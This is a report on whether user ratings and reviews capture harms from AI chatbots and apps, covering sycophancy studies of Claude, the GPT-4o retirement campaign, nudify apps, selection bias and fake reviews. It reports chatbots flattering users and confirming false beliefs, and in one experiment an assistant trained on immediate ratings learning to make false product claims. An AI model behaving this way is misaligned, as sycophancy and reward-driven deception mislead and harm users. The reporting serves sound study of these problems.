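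Even so, the researchers assigned the answers at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the results. Sycophancy made people less willing to repair a relationship and also made them rate the advice more highly. This is the clearest evidence that approval can rise with harm. Users' preference for sycophantic advice also gives developers a commercial reason to leave the problem alone, since a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose customers to one that doesn't.

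### Ratings of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in everyday use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They searched for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that the government is persecuting them, declaring a user's partner toxic, and writing a break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

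To estimate how common such conversations were, the researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model graded each one from "none" to "severe". According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

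The evidence on approval came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the positivity rate for each type of conversation with the rate for the whole sample.

| Type of conversation | Positivity rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Above baseline |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above baseline |
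| Signs that the user had made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to their own values | Below baseline |

Users who had adopted false beliefs told Claude, for example, that it had opened their eyes. Some seemed to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs, and most still held them. People who still hold such beliefs have no reason to complain, which may be why the FTC heard about the delusional man in Utah from his mother. Users who had sent messages drafted by Claude were more likely to recognise a mistake. Many immediately regretted sending them, and some said the message hadn't sounded like them.

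Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. Over 95% of the automated grades were within one level of a human's grade, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The high ratings might reflect something else these conversations shared, such as a warmer tone. Subject matter is a less likely explanation, because the pattern was similar across subjects.

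The researchers also tested whether a reward model used in training would favour disempowering replies, as users had. They took one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 possible replies to each, and the researchers used the reward model to pick the best reply from larger and larger selections. If the reward model had favoured disempowering replies, their share among its picks would have risen as the selection grew. The share neither rose nor fell much, so this reward model didn't seem to amplify or correct the problem.

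The AI model that classified these replies was unreliable, and sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. The standard it applied for disempowerment was also debatable. In one example, an overwhelmed user with a report due hadn't eaten by 1 p.m. and asked the AI to decide what to do next. The classifier flagged a reply that told the user to stop and eat, and rated one that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user as better. Many sensible people would choose the direct answer. Some of the approval for "disempowering" conversations may therefore reflect good judgement by users who wanted a decision and got a reasonable one.

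Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. But the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period of the study. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users or in what people chose to rate.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It made these comments when announcing the model's final retirement from ChatGPT, which took place on February 13, 2026. The campaign began more than three months after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update, so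 its supporters were not defending that version, although GPT-4o still had a reputation for pleasing people.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a study of 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% a practical dependence on it. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a severe blow. Others thought of it as a friend. Many objected that OpenAI had given them no choice.

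In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts by subject and by the reasons given. Of these, 22,879 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
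| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

People who believe approval can rise with harm see users' attachment to a product as a warning in itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who argued that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, the users who depend most on a product may also be its strongest defenders, which makes the product harder to correct.

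The posts can't show whether that happened with GPT-4o. People also defend things that are good for them, and someone who has built a business around a tool has an ordinary reason to object when it disappears. Wu argues that a newer model doesn't necessarily replace what long-term users valued in the old one, and that developers should consider those users' experience when retiring it. To find out whether GPT-4o was harming its defenders, researchers would have to compare their wellbeing with that of similar people who had switched to another model.

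The campaign did show that safety measures can provoke complaints. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. In Wu's collection, 4,540 posts were mainly about this and other interventions that changed how the model behaved. Character.AI's age checks caused a similar reaction.

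The number of posts is also a poor measure of how many people cared. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. That probably understates its appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. Even so, 0.1% of 100 million people would be 100,000, many times the number of accounts that posted.

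### Whether later questions would help

Defenders of user feedback can reply that developers ask for ratings too soon. A person who has just received pleasant advice can judge only how it felt, but a month later they may know how it turned out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found support for this reply in an experiment with shopping assistants. They trained one chatbot on ratings that AI evaluators gave straight after a conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluators had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

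The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the assistant after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and participants gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
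| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were nearly the same, while their later ratings differed greatly. However, the researchers had told every buyer whether the product was suitable. A real customer would also eventually notice a missing feature, but someone who follows bad advice about a quarrel may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship.

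The value of a later question depends on how many users have discovered the truth by then. Suppose people give misleading advice 4 out of 5 at first, and lower their rating to 2 if they learn that it misled them. If a share *r* of them have found out by the time of the survey, the average is

later average = 4 − 2*r*

If honest advice gets a steady 3.7, it will score higher in the survey only when *r* is above 0.15. In the shopping experiment, *r* was 1 for people who bought something, but for a flattering opinion about someone's character, it could stay close to zero for years.

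The low ratings from Claude users who showed regret also seem to support asking for feedback later, since they suggest that people who recognise a harm can reflect it in their ratings. But they don't show that people who act on bad advice usually come to regret it. Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret in the conversation, so low ratings were to be expected. Someone who regretted a message but never told Claude would not have been counted. The study also compared different conversations instead of following the same people as their opinions changed.

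Users who had adopted false beliefs are the hardest case for a follow-up survey. Many had already acted on those beliefs and still gave Claude a thumbs-up. A survey a month later would probably reach some of them while they still believed what Claude had told them.

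## Who gives feedback and who is harmed

Only some of the people who receive a follow-up survey answer it, and they may differ from those who don't. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias, and it affects every channel that relies on volunteers. It matters little when an investigator only wants to know whether a kind of harm exists. But a parent comparing two companion apps by their ratings needs the reviewers of each app to represent everyone it affects, or at least to be unrepresentative in the same way for both apps.

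### Why reviewers differ from other users

People mostly download what they expect to like, a pattern Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang call acquisition bias. As a result, people who distrust companion apps seldom rate one. Users with moderate opinions of a product also have little reason to review it. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this by having every student in a group rate a music album. Most of the students' scores fell near the middle, while Amazon ratings of the same album clustered at the extremes.

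In 2020, Verena Schoenmueller, Oded Netzer and Florian Stahl analysed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found the same tendency. On most platforms, the majority of ratings were very positive, a smaller number were very negative, and few were in between. The pattern was stronger where customers were more selective about what they reviewed.

AppGoblin's *RemakeFace*, a tracking page for an app that puts one person's face on another's body, shows this pattern clearly. By January 18, 2026, the app had about 198,000 ratings on Google Play, of which 71% were five stars, 14% four, 4% three, 1% two and 9% one.

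Developers add to the imbalance by choosing when to ask for reviews. Apple advises them to prompt users at satisfying moments. When an App Store reviewer complained about a photo editor's review prompts, the developer replied that the prompts "should ease up after a while". If an app prompts mainly new users, it collects many first impressions and few reviews from people who have used it for months.

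Scores also tend to rise over time. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online labour market where employers publicly rate the freelancers they hire, and found that the average rating rose by about one star in roughly a decade. Employers' written comments also became warmer, but not by enough to explain the increase. The researchers concluded that employers didn't want to damage a freelancer's income, and that as high scores became normal, a merely good score did more damage. Private ratings, which the freelancers couldn't see, did not rise in the same way.

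App users probably feel less guilty about giving a low rating to a company than to a freelancer, so this explanation may not apply to app stores. High averages are still normal there. According to AppGoblin's *Grok* page, the 1,363 apps that compete for the search term "ai" in Apple's store have an average rating of 4.6, so an unusually safe app can beat the average by at most 0.4 stars.

### How few users give feedback

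RemakeFace had about 8.2 million installs, so roughly 2.4% of installs led to a rating. AppGoblin counted only 388 written reviews, or one for every 21,000 installs, although its count may not cover every country. The tracker's install estimate for xAI's chatbot Grok, 37.4 to 74.7 million, is exactly 50 to 100 times the number of ratings. This suggests that AppGoblin assumed 1–2% of users leave a rating and worked backwards, so its Grok figures can't be used to check the 2.4%.

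Chatbot companies seldom publish the share of their users who vote on answers. Meta's researchers reported that users gave a heart to about 1 message in 1,000. If every user were equally likely to give one, someone who sent 100 messages would have about a 10% chance of giving at least one heart. If a few enthusiasts give most of the hearts, the share of users who ever give one is much smaller. ChatGPT's App Store page shows 8.3 million ratings and mentions "hundreds of millions of users", but dividing one by the other would be misleading because Apple counts ratings by country and the user figure is presumably worldwide.

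Reviews give a biased estimate of how common a harm is when being harmed changes a person's chance of writing one. A low response rate would matter little if respondents were a random sample. A random 1% of a million users is 10,000 people, enough to measure a harm that affects 1% of users to within about 0.2 percentage points.

### How unequal reporting distorts the signal

Suppose an app harms a share *h* of its users. A share *a* of the harmed users write a review that describes the harm, and a share *b* of the other users write a review about something else. The share of reviews that describe the harm is

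*s* = *ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

The table applies this to apps with a million users each, where 1% of unharmed users write a review.

| Users harmed | Share of them who review | Reviews describing harm | Other reviews | Harm as a share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 5% | 500 | 9,900 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.1% | 10 | 9,900 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 5% | 50 | 9,990 | 0.5% |

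The first two apps harm the same number of people, but harm appears in 4.8% of one app's reviews and 0.1% of the other's. A buyer who compares the second and third rows could choose the wrong app. The second app might worsen delusions in people who rarely write reviews, while the third charges people after they cancel. The second harms ten times as many people but has one-fifth as many reviews that mention harm.

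An analyst who wants to work back from reviews to the true rate of harm needs to know how much more or less likely harmed users are to write a review than others. If that ratio is *k* = *a*/*b*, then

*h* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

Reviews alone are not enough to estimate how many users an app harms, because they don't show how likely harmed users are to write one compared with other users. If 1% of reviews describe a harm, the app harms about 0.2% of its users when harmed users are five times as likely as others to review, and about 9% when they are a tenth as likely.

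The ratio of complaints to harm can also change over time. After a news story about a harm, people who had blamed themselves may recognise what happened and write about it, so complaints can multiply while the rate of harm stays the same.

Medical researchers have tried to measure this problem by comparing official reports of side effects with more thorough counts of the same events. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and in the middle half of studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. Estimating the true number from the reports would mean multiplying by about 6 at one end of that range and by 50 at the other.

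Most serious side effects also went unreported. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious side effects was also 95%. These studies mainly concerned health professionals, who are trained to recognise side effects and have an official system for reporting them. App users have neither the training nor such a system, although writing a review takes less effort than filing an official report.

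### Harmed people who seldom review

An app review has to come from the user, so reviews can miss harms that kill the user, whereas a doctor can report a drug side effect that killed a patient. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it was responsible for his death.

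Reviews probably describe moderately serious harms best. A slightly clumsy answer isn't worth writing about, but a lost document or an unexpected charge makes people angry and leaves them able to complain. Someone in a suicidal crisis or a manic episode has more urgent concerns than writing a review, and may still regard the chatbot as their only friend.

Children may also keep quiet because they do not realise that a companion app is harming them, or because they fear that a parent will take the phone away if they mention it. Adults who bought the app for them see only part of what happens.

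Testers can simulate people who won't give feedback, as the Singapore team did with users in crisis, but a developer that relies on its own users' feedback can't control who responds.

### Nudify apps

"Nudify" apps fabricate nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. The user who uploads the photograph is usually not the person in it.

The victim of a nudify app may never have heard of it, but on many other apps, the victims of abuse are also customers. *Weapons of Online Harassment* (2025), a study of social app reviews, found both abusers' and victims' points of view in reviews of dating and chat apps, and some reviews reported stalking and rape.

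*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined AI-made sexual images on the forum 4chan and found that 55.78% of the people targeted were not celebrities, rising to 60.26% in videos. The study argues that earlier research overlooked these victims because they are numerous and scattered, images of each circulate less widely, and the public pays them little attention.

Nudify apps were easy to find. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026 by a US group that investigates large technology companies, identified 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. There were 64 different apps, since 38 were in both stores, and together they had been downloaded 705 million times. The testers used AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist, and either asked an app to undress the woman or swapped her face onto a nude body.

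The download counts don't show how many people used the apps to undress someone, because many of the apps also animate pets or put friends' faces into memes. The group also counted apps that would show a woman in a bikini as well as those that produced nudes. Some developers said they were unaware of the problem. The Polish developer of a dress-up app with more than 10 million downloads agreed that it "should not behave in this way" and strengthened its filters. Developers have a motive to claim ignorance, but if this one was telling the truth, feedback from millions of users had not alerted him.

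For its April follow-up, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for seven search terms, such as "undress" and "face swap". In Apple's store, 18 of the 46 apps could undress women or show them scantily clad, as could 20 of 49 on Google Play. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps. The apps the group found had been downloaded 483 million times in total, and the stores listed 31 of them as suitable for minors. In a third investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), the group found that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 nudify apps.

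In November 2026, news outlets reported on a network that went further to hide what its apps did. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers had linked more than 400 apps and websites that posed as innocent tools. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) gives more detail about the research, by the nonprofit AI Forensics. One app on Google Play offered new hairstyles and outfits to people who installed it from the store in the usual way, but people who came through an ad on Meta's platforms could see a different interface with tools for making sexual images. On September 11, 27 of the network's apps were still on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store.

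An app like this has a single star rating that covers both its visible features and its hidden tools. Someone who used it to preview a new haircut could honestly give it five stars, and a parent who read that review would learn nothing about the hidden tools. Independent testers who installed the app from the store could miss them too. AI Forensics found them by analysing the app's code and the web addresses it connected to.

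### The ratings these apps carried

Several apps that testers or journalists linked to fabricated sexual images had high ratings. The figures in the table come from AppGoblin for RemakeFace, the App Store for DreamFace, AppPricingLab for FaceTool and AppFollow for Grok AI.

| App | What it did | Store | Rating | Ratings or reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RemakeFace | Put a clothed woman's face on a topless body in January tests | Google Play | 4.38 (18 January 2026) | 198,200 |
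| DreamFace | Made a video of a clothed woman dancing topless in January tests | App Store | 4.9 (after the tests) | 14,000 |
| FaceTool | Put a clothed woman's face on a topless body in tests for the April report | Google Play | 4.3 (undated) | 15,300 |
| Grok | Undressed people in photographs on X | App Store | 4.9 (24 July 2026 or later) | 1,310,298 |

RemakeFace's rating is the most useful because it dates from three days before the Tech Transparency Project checked that the apps were available. The rating had fallen by only 0.04 stars in a year. Most raters may never have tried to undress anyone with the apps, so the ratings don't show that users approved of the feature. Still, a shopper could not have used the star ratings to avoid these apps.

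Grok is a larger test, because its misuse became an international scandal. In late December 2025, large numbers of users on the social network X began asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs. By early January, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, people were making nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying requests an hour. Meanwhile, Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that the app rose from 44th to 4th in Apple's store after Christmas, and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play. Some new users may have wanted the feature, and others may have been curious about the news.

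Grok's App Store rating barely changed, if at all. A reviewer there reported it as 4.9 from 446,000 ratings in August 2025, and almost a year later it was still 4.9, from 1.3 million. If both figures come from the same country's store and xAI did not reset the rating, the ratings added in between must have averaged at least 4.8, even allowing for rounding. People posted much of the abuse through Grok's account on X, so the separate Grok app's rating did not directly measure reactions to it. Customers can still use ratings to protest on other people's behalf, as ChatGPT's users did over the Pentagon agreement, but too few of Grok's users did so to change the figure.

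One subscriber who did mention the deepfakes in a review was complaining about xAI's response to them. The subscriber had cancelled because the company's stricter moderation now blocked innocent requests.

Users do sometimes report harm to others. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* describes BAfter, a face-swapping app that was on Google Play from December 2024 until late July 2026. At least six reviewers expressed alarm that people had used it to make sexual images of children. These reviewers could see the abuse because the app opened on a gallery of other users' pictures. Most nudify apps that keep each user's images private would give other customers nothing to report. BAfter is good evidence for searching review text for harm to third parties, but what such a search can find depends on how an app displays its users' images.

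### Remedies and their limits

Developers could invite a random sample of users to give feedback instead of waiting for volunteers. Experiments suggest that asking more people changes the answers. Ioana Marinescu and colleagues found that voluntary reviews of employers had a different distribution from required ones, and that a large enough payment reduced the difference. Andrey Fradkin and David Holtz studied an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for a review. The coupon produced more reviews, and they tended to be more negative.

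Random invitations lose much of their value if few people accept. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 users, 300 reply and 3 of them report a harm. The rate among those who replied is 1%, but the rate among all 1,000 could be as low as 0.3%, if none of the other 700 were harmed, or as high as 70.3%, if all of them were. With 900 replies and 9 reports, the range narrows to 0.9–10.9%. The extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires information about the people who didn't reply.

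Analysts can correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it to match what they know about the whole group of users. Suppose teenagers are 20% of an app's users but write 4% of its reviews. If 3% of teenagers' reviews and 0.5% of adults' reviews describe a harm, then 0.6% of all reviews do. Weighting each age group by its share of users raises the figure to 1.0%.

Giving teenagers' reviews more weight works as a correction only if the teenagers who write reviews resemble those who don't. If harmed teenagers keep quiet, weighting gives more influence to the few reviews from unharmed ones. Weighting also can't help when a group writes no reviews. Outside analysts can't easily weight reviews by age in the first place, because app stores don't display reviewers' ages.

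Neither method reaches people who never used the product. These people need channels that don't require an account or a purchase, such as a complaint form or a hotline. Such channels can work. Apple told US senators in a letter that it had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage (Hart, 2026, drawing on an NBC News report). In Taiwan, victims can turn to a government centre that handles sexual images (林).

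The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims another route. Platforms that host users' posts must remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. A request identifies the image and where it appeared, but the victim usually can't say which app made the image, so thousands of requests might not identify a single product. Investigators could learn more if apps had to attach a hidden label to each image, as long as the label survived screenshots and makers of nudify apps obeyed the rule.

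Surveys of the general population can include victims who would never contact a hotline. Bloomberg reported on a George Mason University survey of 557 US teenagers in which more than half said they had used a nudification tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. Because these shares are so high, it matters a great deal how the researchers recruited the teenagers. The share of victims also leaves out anyone who doesn't yet know that a classmate has made such an image of them.

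## How many reviews are fake

A fake review invents or misrepresents a customer's experience. Its writer may be a paid stranger, an employee of the developer or a rival company. Estimates of the share of reviews that are fake range from 4% to nearly 40%, partly because researchers and companies count different things.

### What the estimates count

Suppose a store receives 1,000 reviews, 150 of them fake. Its filter blocks 100 of the fakes and 10 honest reviews before publication. The store later removes 20 of the 50 fakes that got through. An outside company then runs its own software on the 870 remaining reviews and flags 18 of the 30 fakes and 67 of the 840 honest reviews.

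| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Fake share of submitted reviews | 15% |
| Share of submitted reviews that the store blocked | 11% |
| Fake share of reviews at publication | 5.6% |
| Fake share of reviews still visible after removals | 3.4% |
| Share of visible reviews that the outside software flagged | 9.8% |

All five figures describe the same store. Shoppers need to know the 3.4%, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can also trace reviews to sellers known to have bought them, which gives firm evidence of fraud by those sellers but doesn't show how common fraud is across the store.

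### Where "30% of reviews are fake" comes from

*The Best Book Reviews Money Can Buy*, a 2012 New York Times article, describes a man in Oklahoma whose website had sold 4,531 book reviews. It reports an estimate by Bing Liu, a data-mining expert at the University of Illinois, Chicago, that about one-third of all consumer reviews on the internet were fake, but gives no method or data for it. Liu had found in 2008 that 60% of Amazon reviews gave five stars, and argued that many of these must be invented because almost nobody wants to write a five-star review. The high share of five-star reviews is weak evidence of fraud, since honest reviewers also give high scores to products they chose themselves.

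Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), a study for the UK government, traces a similar "commonly-cited" estimate, 31%, to Fakespot, a company whose software checked reviews for shoppers. Fortune (2019) reported that such software can mistake honest behaviour for fraud, for example when a product's loyal fans all post at once. Fakespot also had a commercial reason to find many fakes, because shoppers who trust reviews don't need a tool to check them.

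Others have since repeated the number without naming either source. The publication Indicator says in a guide for investigators that between 30% and nearly 40% of reviews are fake, "according to some estimates". Alma Economics averaged the 31% with its own, much lower estimate to decide how many fake reviews to show people in an experiment.

At the other extreme, the World Economic Forum's *Fake online reviews cost $152 billion a year* (2021) put the share at 4%, using official figures and reports from companies such as Amazon, Yelp and Tripadvisor. These companies can count only the fakes they detect, and they have little reason to draw attention to the ones they miss.

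### Reviews that Yelp filtered

Yelp moves reviews that its software flags as suspicious to a separate page, where researchers can still read them. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas used these filtered reviews to study fraud in *Fake It Till You Make It*. They collected about 316,000 reviews of more than 3,600 Boston restaurants, of which Yelp had filtered 16%. The share varies by type of business. Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported that Yelp filtered about 25% of reviews across all the businesses on its site.

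Suspicious reviews were more common where restaurants had more to gain from them. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews, and chains, which depend less on Yelp, had fewer. Suspicious negative reviews were more common for restaurants that faced more competition. Luca and Zervas also studied businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught trying to buy reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

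The 16% is still the share of reviews that Yelp's software suspected were fake. Zervas told The Harvard Crimson that Yelp may filter out real reviews and miss fake ones. The filter was more likely to hide extreme reviews and those from new accounts, according to MarTech's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts*. Its mistakes could matter for safety, because someone who opens an account to report a serious harm will probably write an extreme review.

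### Amazon sellers who bought reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) studies Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in large private Facebook groups. The researchers found the products by following these groups, then tracked each product's ratings, reviews and sales rank on Amazon. Their data cover about 1,500 products from 26 groups, plus 2,714 competing products, between October 2019 and November 2020.

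After sellers bought reviews, a product's average rating and number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. Some of these products already had many reviews and high ratings, so a long record of praise doesn't rule out fraud. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. These honest complaints appeared only after customers had bought the product. From the drop in ratings, He and colleagues concluded that sellers mostly used fake reviews to promote low-quality goods.

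The study is the best evidence here of how sellers use fake reviews, but it can't show what share of Amazon reviews are fake, because the researchers chose products whose sellers were buying fake reviews. About 34% of the reviews in the data were for such products. That is close to Liu's one-third, but it isn't the share of reviews that were fake, since many of them came from ordinary customers.

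### The UK government's estimate

Alma Economics used the same data to train software that estimates how common fake reviews are. The software relied heavily on whether products had reviewers in common. Dishonest sellers draw on a fairly small pool of paid reviewers, so the same people tend to review many of their products. Adding measures of the reviews' wording did not improve the predictions.

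Alma then applied the software to about 1.8 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to October 2018. It classified as fake 11.1% of reviews for home and kitchen products, 11.5% for sports and outdoor goods, and 12.9% for electronics. On eight other shopping sites the share ranged from 32.5% to 46.1%, but Alma had far fewer reviews from those sites and urged much more caution about those results. The average across all nine sites, weighted by number of reviews, is 15%, the top of the published range of 11–15%.

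The estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests. The training data showed which products had sellers who bought reviews, but not which reviews were fake. If a seller bought 50 of a product's 200 reviews, the software could not learn which 50. The result may therefore be closer to the share of reviews that belong to suspicious products, which would overstate the share that are fake.

The software's test score also looks suspiciously high. It was right more than 99.9% of the time, while a simpler model with the same information was right about 83% of the time. Alma seems to have split the data into training and test sets by review rather than by product. If so, the software could have scored well by recognising products it had already seen, and may have been much less accurate on new ones.

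The age of the data is also easy to miss. *DMCC Bill in focus*, an article by the law firm TLT about planned UK legislation, described 11–15% of reviews as "now fake", although the Amazon reviews in the data were about five years old at the time.

In a separate experiment, Alma asked 4,818 people in the UK to choose between three similar products, all rated 4.5 stars. Well-written fake reviews made people 3.1% more likely to choose a product, and badly written ones made them 5.3% less likely. A notice that the site took steps against misleading content had no significant effect. Participants weren't spending their own money, so real shoppers may be more careful.

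### Google Maps and the Transparency Company

The Transparency Company, which sells software for detecting fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It classified nearly 14% as "highly suspicious or likely fake" (press release, *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews*, 2024). Its software looks for 170 signs of fraud, but the method is secret, so outsiders can't check how often the software is wrong.

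The Tynan Files' *Did that product really earn its five-star rating?* adds that all the reviews came from Google Maps and that the company counted only fake positive reviews. The company's founder, Curtis Boyd, thought the true share was probably twice as high. The newsletter also reported plans for a badge for businesses to show their reviews were genuine, and an app for shoppers. Boyd had another interest in the subject through his other company, Objection.co, which helps businesses get fraudulent reviews removed, according to MarTech's *Fake reviews problem is much worse than people know*.

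The press release includes outside praise from Greg Sterling, a co-founder of the marketing publication Near Media, on the importance of the findings. The Transparency Company sponsors Near Media's podcast, which featured the report in the episode *Review Fraud & Its Economic Impact*.

The 14% could still be right, and it is close to the results for Yelp and the UK. The company's estimate of the damage, $2,385 a year per US household, is harder to accept. Alma estimated the loss for the whole UK at £50–312 million a year, or roughly £2–11 per household. Some difference is reasonable, because hiring a bad lawyer costs more than buying a bad kettle and Alma left out the effect of inflated star ratings, but those two factors would have to account for a more than 100-fold gap.

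### What the platforms report

Large platforms know more than outsiders about who is posting reviews. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that Amazon has argued that outside detectors lack the data that reveal patterns of abuse. Platforms mostly publish how many reviews they stopped, which makes them look vigilant, rather than how many fakes they think remain.

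The table uses Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), Google's 2025 safety report for its app store, Google's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* and Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience*. For the review site Trustpilot, the number of removals comes from TechInformed, and the number of reviews posted comes from SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*.

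| Platform and year | What the company counted | Number | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store, 2025 | Fraudulent ratings and reviews blocked before they appeared | Nearly 195 million of over 1.3 billion | 15% |
| Google Play, 2025 | Spam ratings and reviews blocked | 160 million | No total given |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Reviews blocked or removed for breaking any policy | Over 292 million, with over 1 billion published | 23% |
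| Amazon, 2025 | Suspected fake reviews blocked | "Hundreds of millions" | No total given |
| Trustpilot, 2024 | Fake reviews removed | 4.5 million, with 61 million posted | 7% |

Readers can't use these shares to rank the platforms by honesty. Google Maps has rules against many things besides fake reviews, such as abuse and irrelevant posts. A platform with a high share may also attract more fraud or catch more of it.

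The number of reviews Apple blocks is a poor guide to how many fakes shoppers see. If Apple caught 90% of fakes and blocked no honest reviews, about 22 million fakes got through, or 2% of the reviews it published. If it caught only half, 195 million got through, or 18%. Apple doesn't publish an estimate of the share it catches.

Some fakes clearly get through. Kay Dean, a former federal criminal investigator who runs the watchdog group Fake Review Watch, told ABC News that she can find hundreds or even thousands on any given day without automated tools. The suspicious 14% of reviews on Google Maps had presumably passed Google's own filter too.

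### Fake reviews of mobile and AI apps

Apple and Google don't break their totals down by type of app, so neither gives a figure for AI apps. Independent research on app stores is also limited. In 2019, Daniel Martens and Walid Maalej published a study of 43 services that supplied fake app reviews. They compared about 60,000 fake reviews with 62 million reviews from Apple's store and trained software that caught 91% of the fakes in a test. They set the share of fakes in the test at a tenth, roughly the share reported in studies of other industries, so the test doesn't measure how common fakes are in app stores.

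*Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that DoubleVerify, a company that helps advertisers avoid fraud, found fraudsters using AI-written reviews to trick people into downloading malicious apps. According to ABC News, some of these apps could hijack a device or run advertisements constantly. DoubleVerify profits from concern about fraud, and it reported a "significant increase" without giving a rate. Still, its finding suggests that fake praise may be most common where buyers most need a warning, because developers of harmful apps have more to hide.

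### How far fake praise moves a rating

If *q* is the average of the honest ratings and a share *f* of all the displayed ratings are fake five-star ones, then

displayed rating = (1 − *f*)*q* + 5*f*

With 15% fakes and an honest average of 3.5, the store displays about 3.7.

| Honest average | With 5% fakes | With 15% fakes | With 30% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.25 |
| 3.5 | 3.58 | 3.73 | 3.95 |
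| 4.6 | 4.62 | 4.66 | 4.72 |

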